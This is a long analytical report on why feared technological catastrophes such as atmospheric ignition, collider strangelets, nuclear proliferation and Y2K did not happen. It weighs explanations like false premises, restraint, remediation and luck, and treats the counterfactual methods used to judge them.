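# What stopped predicted technological catastrophes from happening

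## How to tell why a predicted catastrophe did not happen

Since the 1940s, scientists, engineers and officials have repeatedly warned that new technologies could cause national or even global disasters. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in the 1990s computer specialists feared widespread software failures when the year 2000 began. None of these disasters happened on the scale feared. People still disagree about why, and the answer matters because these cases come up whenever experts warn about something new, including advanced AI. The record is a reason to discount new warnings if the experts misunderstood the danger, but a reason to act on them if governments and companies prevented the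 disasters by acting on earlier ones.

When a predicted disaster does not happen, the outcome alone cannot show whether the warning was mistaken or people heeded it in time. Accounts of the year 2000 problem (Y2K), for example, differ. Thomas (2017), who had led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and audited the programme at Britain's air traffic control service, holds that repair work, some of it heroic, made the consequences much milder. The economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on the problem was unproductive or at least misdirected. In a separate piece, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalled that when the date passed without incident, "everyone claimed victory".

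A predicted catastrophe here means a large harm that credible experts or officials publicly said a technology would or might well cause. Forecasting a new case from past ones requires a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to inform the forecast, and a base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. An insurer pricing cover for a timber warehouse might use all the timber warehouses in the region as the reference class. If three in a hundred burn down each year, the base rate is 3% a year. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar enough. The fire rate among warehouses with sprinklers is a poor guide to the risk for one without them, and a technology that somebody made safe may be just as poor a guide to one that nobody has made safe.

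### Six explanations

Four explanations recur in arguments over failed warnings. A *false premise* means that the mechanism of harm did not exist or was far weaker than feared. A nuclear fire, for example, cannot spread through the air because air loses heat too fast. A *technical barrier* means that the harm was possible in principle, but few or no people could cause it. Would-be bioterrorists have mostly failed to produce and spread a pathogen that kills on a large scale. *Commercial failure* means that the technology was unprofitable, so nobody deployed it at the feared scale. Airlines bought so few supersonic airliners that the large fleets whose exhaust had worried atmospheric scientists were never built. *Restraint* means that laws, treaties, funding rules or self-regulation limited the technology, as when governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals under a treaty.

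The historical cases require two more explanations. *Remediation* is work that removes a real fault before it can do the harm, as when programmers rewrote date-handling code in the late 1990s. Unlike restraint, it leaves the technology in use at full scale. *Luck* means that the harm could have happened under the conditions that held, but by chance did not. Cold War early-warning systems sometimes reported missile attacks that were not happening, and nobody launched in reply partly because of who was on duty.

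Some of these reasons last longer than others. A nuclear fire in the atmosphere will be as impossible in 2100 as it was in 1945. Better tools can overcome a technical barrier, and an aircraft that is unprofitable today may become profitable if fuel prices change. Restraint lasts as long as the parties comply. Repairing one fault does not prevent the next, and having been lucky once gives no protection the second time.

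### Warnings that make themselves false

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction about human affairs can change what people do and so prove false. This is usually called a self-defeating prediction. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of warnings that population growth would end in mass starvation. Those warnings helped spur the agricultural research that has since made such famine unlikely.

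The label fits only if the hazard was real, the warning prompted the action, and the action made the difference. The second condition is debatable in the famine example, because plant breeders also had ordinary reasons to want bigger harvests. If people act on a warning about a hazard that never existed, the prediction fails because its premise was false, however much effort they put into the response.

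In the preparedness paradox, a society prepares well and suffers little damage, which leads people to think that the danger was small and the preparation unnecessary. Vaccination programmes face a similar problem. *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of Israel's 2013 polio campaign, quotes a public health physician who describes success as "shooting yourself in the leg", because years of successful prevention make it very hard to persuade people to vaccinate.

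People who raised a false alarm can also claim that preparation prevented the catastrophe. A man who scatters powder on a railway line to keep elephants away can cite the absence of elephants as proof that the powder works, even if there were never any nearby. The absence of a catastrophe is not enough to show either that preparation worked or that the alarm was false, so both conclusions need other evidence.

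In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 environmental and health cases that other writers had described as false alarms or over-regulation. They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist, meaning 67% or more on a scale borrowed from climate science. Four cases passed: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. A US federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir, though several writers had dismissed it as a threat to American forests. In another third of the cases,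 the science was unsettled, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of this work for labelling highly uncertain risks "real" on questionable criteria. The objection is partly right, at least as a reason not to treat four in 88 as the rate at which experts raise false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's definition leaves out every alarm on which no regulator acted. It therefore excludes the claimed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, though a scare of that kind may well rest on a false premise. Despite the objection, showing that a premise is false still requires positive evidence that the mechanism does not work.

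### Three counterfactual tests

Saying that a treaty or a repair prevented a catastrophe is a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's 1973 account of such claims, in which a cause is "something that makes a difference". An actual event *e* causally depends on another actual event *c* if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. Lewis later extended the account to absences, such as a catastrophe that did not happen. A counterfactual test applies the same idea to history by supposing that one possible cause was absent and using timing, comparison groups or models to work out what would have followed.

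Lewis also held that the imagined past should match the real one until the moment of the change, or just before it. Someone who imagines that an ozone treaty was never signed should therefore keep the laboratory findings, the public's worry and whatever work firms had already done on substitutes, and consider where these would have led on their own. It is easy to imagine that nobody knew about the problem either, but this wrongly credits the treaty with the effects of the science.

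The easiest test is to check whether the proposed cause came before the danger passed. A law that came into force after the danger had passed cannot explain why it passed. But firms often act on a law they expect, and in that case the relevant date is when they began to expect it. Even a law that came first may not have helped. Public alarm might produce a ban one year and a collapse in orders the next without the ban having contributed to the collapse.

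Where possible, it is more telling to check whether places that failed to act fared worse than those that acted. Before 2000, according to Quiggin, the dominant view was that most large organisations in English-speaking countries had fixed the date problem in time and that the results elsewhere would be dire. Afterwards, sceptics could point to South Korea and Russia, which avoided serious harm despite preparing less, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. But the comparison works only if both groups face the same hazard. Scientific American questioned how much Y2K could have mattered to a nomad in central Asia, and a country with few computers is a poor control for one that depends on them. Places that do nothing may also benefit from the work of places that act, for instance by importing software that has already been repaired.

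Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, defended Y2K spending by comparing it to fire insurance. An owner who skips the premium and has no fire has been lucky, and that does not make the premium a waste. This argument works well for a single firm, but it weakens as more firms that skipped the spending avoid trouble, because many independent firms are unlikely to all be lucky.

Some hazards affect every place, which leaves no unaffected place for comparison. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can gases, mix through the whole atmosphere, so every country is exposed to what all of them emit. The remaining option is to model the world without the action. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated an atmosphere in which nobody had regulated CFCs. A simulation like this is credible to the extent that its parts have passed tests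 against real-world evidence, and omissions make it less credible. Newman and colleagues stress that laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations firmly support the link between CFCs and ozone loss. *It's official*, a geoscience blog post on the study, finds the main result persuasive but notes that the model did not include the warming effect of the extra CFCs on the sea surface.

A harder problem is that any such model has to assume the amount of the chemicals that companies would have kept making, which no instrument can measure. The problem is worse for models of what governments or terrorists would have done, because they consist almost entirely of such assumptions.

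### When several causes would each have been enough

Testing causes by removing them one at a time can mislead. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2004) discusses an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott, in which a fielder catches a ball heading towards a window, and a high, thick wall stands between the fielder and the window. Without the fielder, the wall would have stopped the ball, and without the wall, the fielder would still have caught it. The test therefore implies that neither protected the window, even though it would have broken without both of them.

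Lewis thought people were right to feel torn about whether the fielder saved the window. The ball never reached the wall, so the fielder must have saved the window, but the window was safe whatever the fielder did. Lewis considered either answer defensible, depending on whether one takes seriously the possibilities in which the ball clears the wall or smashes through it.

The same problem arises with a ban in place of the fielder and bad economics in place of the wall. If a government bans an aircraft that no airline could fly at a profit, lifting the ban alone would not put the aircraft into service, and neither would cheaper fuel while the ban holds. Whether the ban mattered depends on how far-fetched it is to imagine cheaper fuel, or a government willing to cover the losses. Anyone judging a historical case therefore has to state which other protections they assume stay in place, and has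 to consider removing causes together as well as one at a time.

A backup may also stay idle until someone needs it, and so leave little trace in the archives. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. If the first had not fired, the second would have. Similarly, legislators may leave a branch of research alone because its scientists already police themselves. The lack of a law is then poor evidence that legislators would have done nothing if the scientists had not policed themselves.

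Few protections are certain, so a cause can matter a great deal without being decisive. Lewis amended the definition to allow for this: *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been much lower. If the fielder drops one ball in ten and the wall independently lets one in twenty through, the window breaks once in 200 throws (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). Without the fielder, it breaks once in 20. The fielder therefore cuts the risk to a tenth, even though the window would very probably have survived any one throw anyway.

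If a precaution cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 3%, it is well worth taking, even though the catastrophe probably would not have happened without it. There would still have been a 70% chance that nothing happened without the precaution, and in that case many people would have called the warning false.

### The choice of cases

This report examines eight cases: the fear that a bomb or a particle collider would destroy the Earth; forecasts of many nuclear-armed states and of nuclear war; the threat to the ozone layer from supersonic airliners; the threat to the ozone layer from CFCs; the fear that recombinant DNA (genes spliced between organisms) would cause new epidemics; self-replicating nanomachines; Y2K; and mass-casualty bioterrorism. Each case needed a public and specific warning of large harm, and enough time had to have passed to judge that warning. The set also had to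 include at least one strong example of each of the six explanations.

The eight warnings were chosen to cover a range of causes, an approach that Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, call the diverse case method. They also explain why choosing so few cases at random would be unreliable. They had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population whose true average was 0.5. The sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009 when each sample had a thousand cases and about 0.128 when each had five, so a single small sample could easily be far from the true average. Choosing for variety doesn't preserve the proportions of the causes, so if restraint explained three of the eight cases, we could not infer its share among all the warnings ever made. The cases also can't give a base rate for catastrophe, because all eight have the same outcome.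 Collier and Mahoney, in *Selection Bias in Qualitative Research*, list this design among the sources of systematic error.

Some of these cases involve disasters that could never have happened, such as the burning atmosphere. They are included because people who hear a new warning do not yet know whether the outcome is possible, and they can learn something from how experts came to fear an impossible disaster and how they ruled it out. Mahoney and Goertz's "Possibility Principle", a well-known rule for choosing non-events, would exclude these cases as irrelevant because it admits only those "where the outcome of interest is possible". *Appendix F*, a methodological appendix on negative cases, quotes and qualifies this principle.

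## The fear that a bomb or a particle collider would destroy the Earth

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. They belonged to what became the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first one. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, was also interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy if they are hot enough. He asked what the heat of a fission bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused, and the heat released made neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

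*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan) contains a 1991 interview about the episode with Hans Bethe, who had headed the project's theoretical division. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to take the question to a superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and, by his own account, soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Compton never saw the figures and kept worrying. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that only further experiments could settle the question.

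### Why the air does not burn

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. They argued that fusion could spread through the air only if it supplied energy faster than radiation carried it away. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires a very high temperature. The fragments carry up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and share it with the nuclei around them, which keeps the gas hot. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes.

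Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would fuse and release the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, they wrote, "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, but reaching the worrying temperatures would have taken bombs far bigger than any then planned. In a fireball that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and remove still more energy.

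The three physicists were more cautious at the end of the report. They allowed a "distant probability" that burning might spread in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and they recommended further work.

Bethe (1946) had already argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb could not ignite the air or the oceans, using the stars for comparison. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about 1 million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain plenty of the same elements, and even their most important reactions take millions of years to use up the fuel. Stars stay hot because radiation escapes from them slowly, but a small hot region in air or water loses its heat almost at once. Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would produce heat at least 10<sup>26</sup> times too slowly to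 replace this loss. He added that nuclear war was an "immeasurably greater danger".

Later work strengthened the conclusion. Wiescher and Langanke report that physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion in the early 1950s and found it less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. The fear returned in 1975, when the physicist H. C. Dudley published "The Ultimate Catastrophe". Batzel (1975) replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* for the weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air with greatly inflated reaction rates. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons. The simulated nitrogen reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In a model sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses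 most easily, the later burning added 0.006%. Weaver and Wood later showed, in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 magazine article, in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton saying he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Buck wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes both this account and Bethe's 1976 reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

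Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, tried to trace the source of the figure. The 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. When asked in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Compton probably did say something of the kind to Buck, since he lived until 1962 and, as far as Kent knew, never corrected her.

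Bethe was right that no calculation had produced odds of three in a million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also used the word "impossible" in the summary of their 1946 report, but they concluded only that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. By 1976, measurements had made a flat denial easier to defend. Compton's figure is better evidence of how much risk a senior official thought tolerable in a war against Nazi Germany than of the actual odds. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

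### Strangelets, vacuum decay and cosmic rays

A similar fear arose in 1999 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed a suggestion that RHIC might make black holes, then mentioned another speculative possibility, that it might make particles called strangelets. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported the story. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the risks.

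Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways the collider might destroy the Earth. They dismissed black holes quickly, because gravity between the colliding particles would be at least 10<sup>22</sup> times weaker than the nuclear force. Vacuum decay was harder to exclude by theory alone. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

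A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which are absent from ordinary nuclei. It would be dangerous only if large lumps of strange matter were stable, very small lumps lasted long enough to have an effect, the collider could make one, and it carried a negative charge. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei and might keep growing, whereas a positive one would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) estimated that a negative strangelet would sink to the Earth's centre once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram, and might eventually turn the planet into a ball some 100 metres in radius.

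Both groups checked the theory against cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter and with each other for billions of years. About 10<sup>47</sup> natural collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the region of space and time from which the effects of vacuum decay could have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup> on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

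The obvious evidence against dangerous strangelets is the Moon's survival. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays and has survived about 10<sup>28</sup> energetic collisions between iron nuclei. Dar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it could stop. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

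Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rarer head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, which would later explode. Astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to less than 10<sup>-19</sup> per collision. At RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, the chance is less than 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year, or 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> over its planned ten years.

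This argument has a gap too. A strangelet that decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second might do its damage in a laboratory but vanish in space long before reaching a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded the point and relied on the theory instead. They also observed that assuming such a short lifetime undermines the astronomical evidence but doesn't make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

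### What counts as a small enough risk

Kent's objection was that these bounds, taken alone, were nowhere near reassuring. Multiplying each by the 6 billion people then alive gives the number of deaths it would allow on average:

| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> | 0.12 |
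| Rate of exploding stars, fast destruction of the Earth (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 120 |
| Rate of exploding stars, slow destruction (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, least favourable assumptions (Jaffe and colleagues) | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 60,000 |

Kent argued that a bound of 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> on the risk of destroying the Earth cannot by itself show that an experiment is acceptable, because it allows up to 120 expected deaths and no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about 10<sup>-15</sup> a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10<sup>-22</sup>.

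Some physicists rejected the exercise. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others at the laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify imposing an avoidable one. He gave more weight to the complaint that his limits ignored the benefits of research, which might include life-saving discoveries.

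Kent was right about the bounds, and the Brookhaven reviewers partly agreed. They had first written that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. But a bound is only the largest risk that the evidence does not rule out. Kent wrote that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct, and in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* he accepted that flaws in the astronomical bounds did not affect the theoretical case. The dispute is therefore about how far to trust the theory.

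### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put that question into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is sound, is the only part of the formula that a safety report supplies. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and that the chance its argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed are each one in a thousand. The first term is then about 10<sup>-9</sup> and the second is 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup> = 10<sup>-6</sup>. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

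Serious errors do happen in weapons physics. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), it was expected to yield six megatons but yielded 15. The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high, but their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel. Ord and colleagues say this reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

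An error of a factor of two and a half would not have overturned Bethe's case against ignition, where the margin was a factor of 10<sup>26</sup>. An overlooked reaction could in principle cause a larger error, but the comparison with stars guards against that too. Any reaction among these elements that ran quickly at up to 20 million degrees would have shown up in the stars, even if nobody had thought to calculate it.

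The strangelet bound is more vulnerable to an error in its derivation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the derivation by Dar and colleagues. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the derivation would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw. The risk from a flawed derivation would then exceed the yearly bound of 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> unless the chance of catastrophe, given a flaw, were below about one in 1.5 million. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw. The argument had ignored that observers can exist only where planets have survived. Their corrected bound was 10<sup>-12</sup> a year, lower than the original.

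As that outcome suggests, the formula is hard to apply because nobody knows what to enter for P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. A flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and a catastrophe may remain very improbable after the proof fails if it also requires several unlikely things to be true of nature. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that the number is hard to estimate, but they thought it bold to assume a tiny value without an argument. To the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, they replied that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so *not* dropping one seems just as likely to cause it.

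The practical remedy is to add arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. Giddings and Mangano (2008) did this for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Several theories imply that any microscopic black hole the LHC made would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no ill effect. If black holes were both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, would trap them. Any black holes able to consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be billions of years old.

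Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, though Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10<sup>-40</sup>. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, such a figure is a poor guide to the risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it is vastly larger. The survival of white dwarfs is better grounds for confidence, because it is still evidence of safety if the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong.

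### Verdict

Nuclear explosions did not ignite the atmosphere because the fear that they could was mistaken. Restraint did not prevent the catastrophe, since the United States carried out the first test in July 1945 and Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since. There was no fault to repair, and luck played no part, because the air would not have ignited however many times the test was repeated. The result would have been the same if nobody had calculated the risk beforehand.

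The calculation mattered to the decision, since Compton apparently would have stopped the project if the answer had been worse. Physicists could do it because the feared catastrophe depended on a specific mechanism governed by well-tested physics, and nothing comparable exists for advanced AI. They were right before the 1945 test, on strong but incomplete evidence. Bethe later told Horgan that the question was settled by then, but the surviving report is dated a year after the test, and the key measurements came later still.

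For the colliders, too, by far the most likely explanation is that the premise was false. There was almost certainly no catastrophe for cancelling RHIC or the LHC to prevent. This is most certain for vacuum decay and black holes, where the astronomical evidence is strong. It is a little less certain for strangelets, because physicists cannot calculate precisely how strange matter behaves and each astronomical bound has a known loophole. A disaster would still have required several separate pieces of theory to be wrong at once.

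## Forecasts of many nuclear-armed states and of nuclear war

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether there was still any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). The four were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy then imagined a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations.

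Nine states have nuclear weapons in 2026. The laws of physics prevent a nuclear explosion from igniting the atmosphere, but they did not limit the number of nuclear-armed states, because a nuclear weapon works for any government that can build one.

Kennedy warned of a possible total of 15 to 25 nuclear states, and made his forecast for 1970 conditional on diplomacy failing. People often retell this warning as a flat prediction. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts, says he predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states. Kennedy was also arguing for a treaty at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasize the bad case.

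### The forecasts and the count

A month before the news conference, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that at least eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade. Yusuf collects this and many similar forecasts, some secret and some public.

| Forecast | Countries | Which of them got weapons |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden able to within ten years | France (1960) |
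| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to within five years | France (1960), China (1964); India later |
| McNamara, 1963 | Eight within a decade | China (1964), Israel (about 1967); India and South Africa later |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Eight more between 1975 and 1985 | Pakistan and South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten with the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa |

Some of these lists covered only which countries were able to make atomic weapons, but some readers mistook ability for intention. In 1960, for example, the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it was able to make them. Canada had not made any, although the British writers Beaton and John Maddox reckoned it had been able to since 1957.

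McNamara's memorandum was a better forecast than the headline number taken from it, because it also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. Among countries without nuclear weapons, it rated China's motivation high, Israel's and Egypt's moderate to high, and West Germany's moderate. Of these four, China and Israel had weapons within ten years. None of the five countries whose motivation it rated low or unclear did, though India tested a device in 1974. Kennedy left the ratings out of his public remarks.

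Forecasters also sometimes underestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date. North Korea, which tested in 2006, was not among the ten countries the CIA listed in 1975. Even so, Yusuf finds that most forecasts overestimated proliferation, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, blames a "proliferation paradigm", a shared view of history that shaped what American experts expected and limited the policies they could imagine.

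The best evidence on motive is the number of countries that began and then stopped. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. (A second published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes; when a programme begins is a matter of judgement.) So 21 countries considered the bomb but never acquired it, and 14 of them stopped before launching a programme. Most of the 21 therefore stopped before they met the harder engineering problems.

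The ten states that have built nuclear weapons are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which built six weapons and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the nuclear weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the development of a nuclear weapon into similar stages and used statistical models to estimate what makes a country move from one to the next. Countries with dangerous rivals were more likely to proceed, and those under a great power's protection were less likely to. But so few countries have reached the last stage that reclassifying two or three of them can change the results.

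### How hard the bomb was to build

The earliest attempt to stop the spread relied on secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before the discovery of fission, and in 1936 got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* recounts that in 1939 and 1940 Szilard persuaded leading scientists and journal editors to withhold fission research so that Germany could not use it. This may have delayed the spread during the war, but it could not keep the basic knowledge secret for decades. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that even countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, eventually built weapons.

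The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that outsiders had long overrated the technical barrier to building a bomb. The hardest part is getting the nuclear material. In his history of uranium enrichment by centrifuge, one way to get it, Kemp found that small teams had succeeded with modest resources and little foreign help. In Kemp's view, export controls can slow a determined country but rarely stop it, and most countries have no bomb mainly because they have not tried to get one.

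Countries that tried to build nuclear weapons have had a harder time since 1970. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans argues that rulers in countries with weak institutions managed their projects badly, rushing and bullying their scientists, who then made slow progress or none. Iraq and Libya both spent heavily and never got a weapon.

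The slowdown has other possible causes, however. The later programmes faced tighter export controls and tended to be in poorer countries, and in 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor. These changes came at about the same time, so Hymans's averages cannot show how much of the delay was self-inflicted.

Some political scientists put more weight on ability than Kemp does, and argue that countries able to get the bomb, often with foreign help, are the most likely to seek it. Their argument has some merit. Yusuf also concludes that outside assistance was a major factor over the long run, and Gartzke and Kroenig cite a finding that technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has raised the likelihood of proliferation.

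But nuclear power has not led to as many weapons programmes as we would expect if technical ability were the main constraint, as Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). A civil programme gives a country useful skills, but it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and leaves the country exposed to foreign suppliers cutting it off. According to Asterisk, about two dozen countries keep some capacity to build a weapon as a hedge. Poor technology does not explain why Japan and Germany have no bomb, though it may well have stopped Libya from building one.

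### What the treaty added

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

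Nearly every country is now formally bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later withdrew (Taipei Times, 2024). Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from the Asterisk essay, calls the treaty "more signal than barrier" in its early years. France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out, and inspectors had little power to find what a member had not declared.

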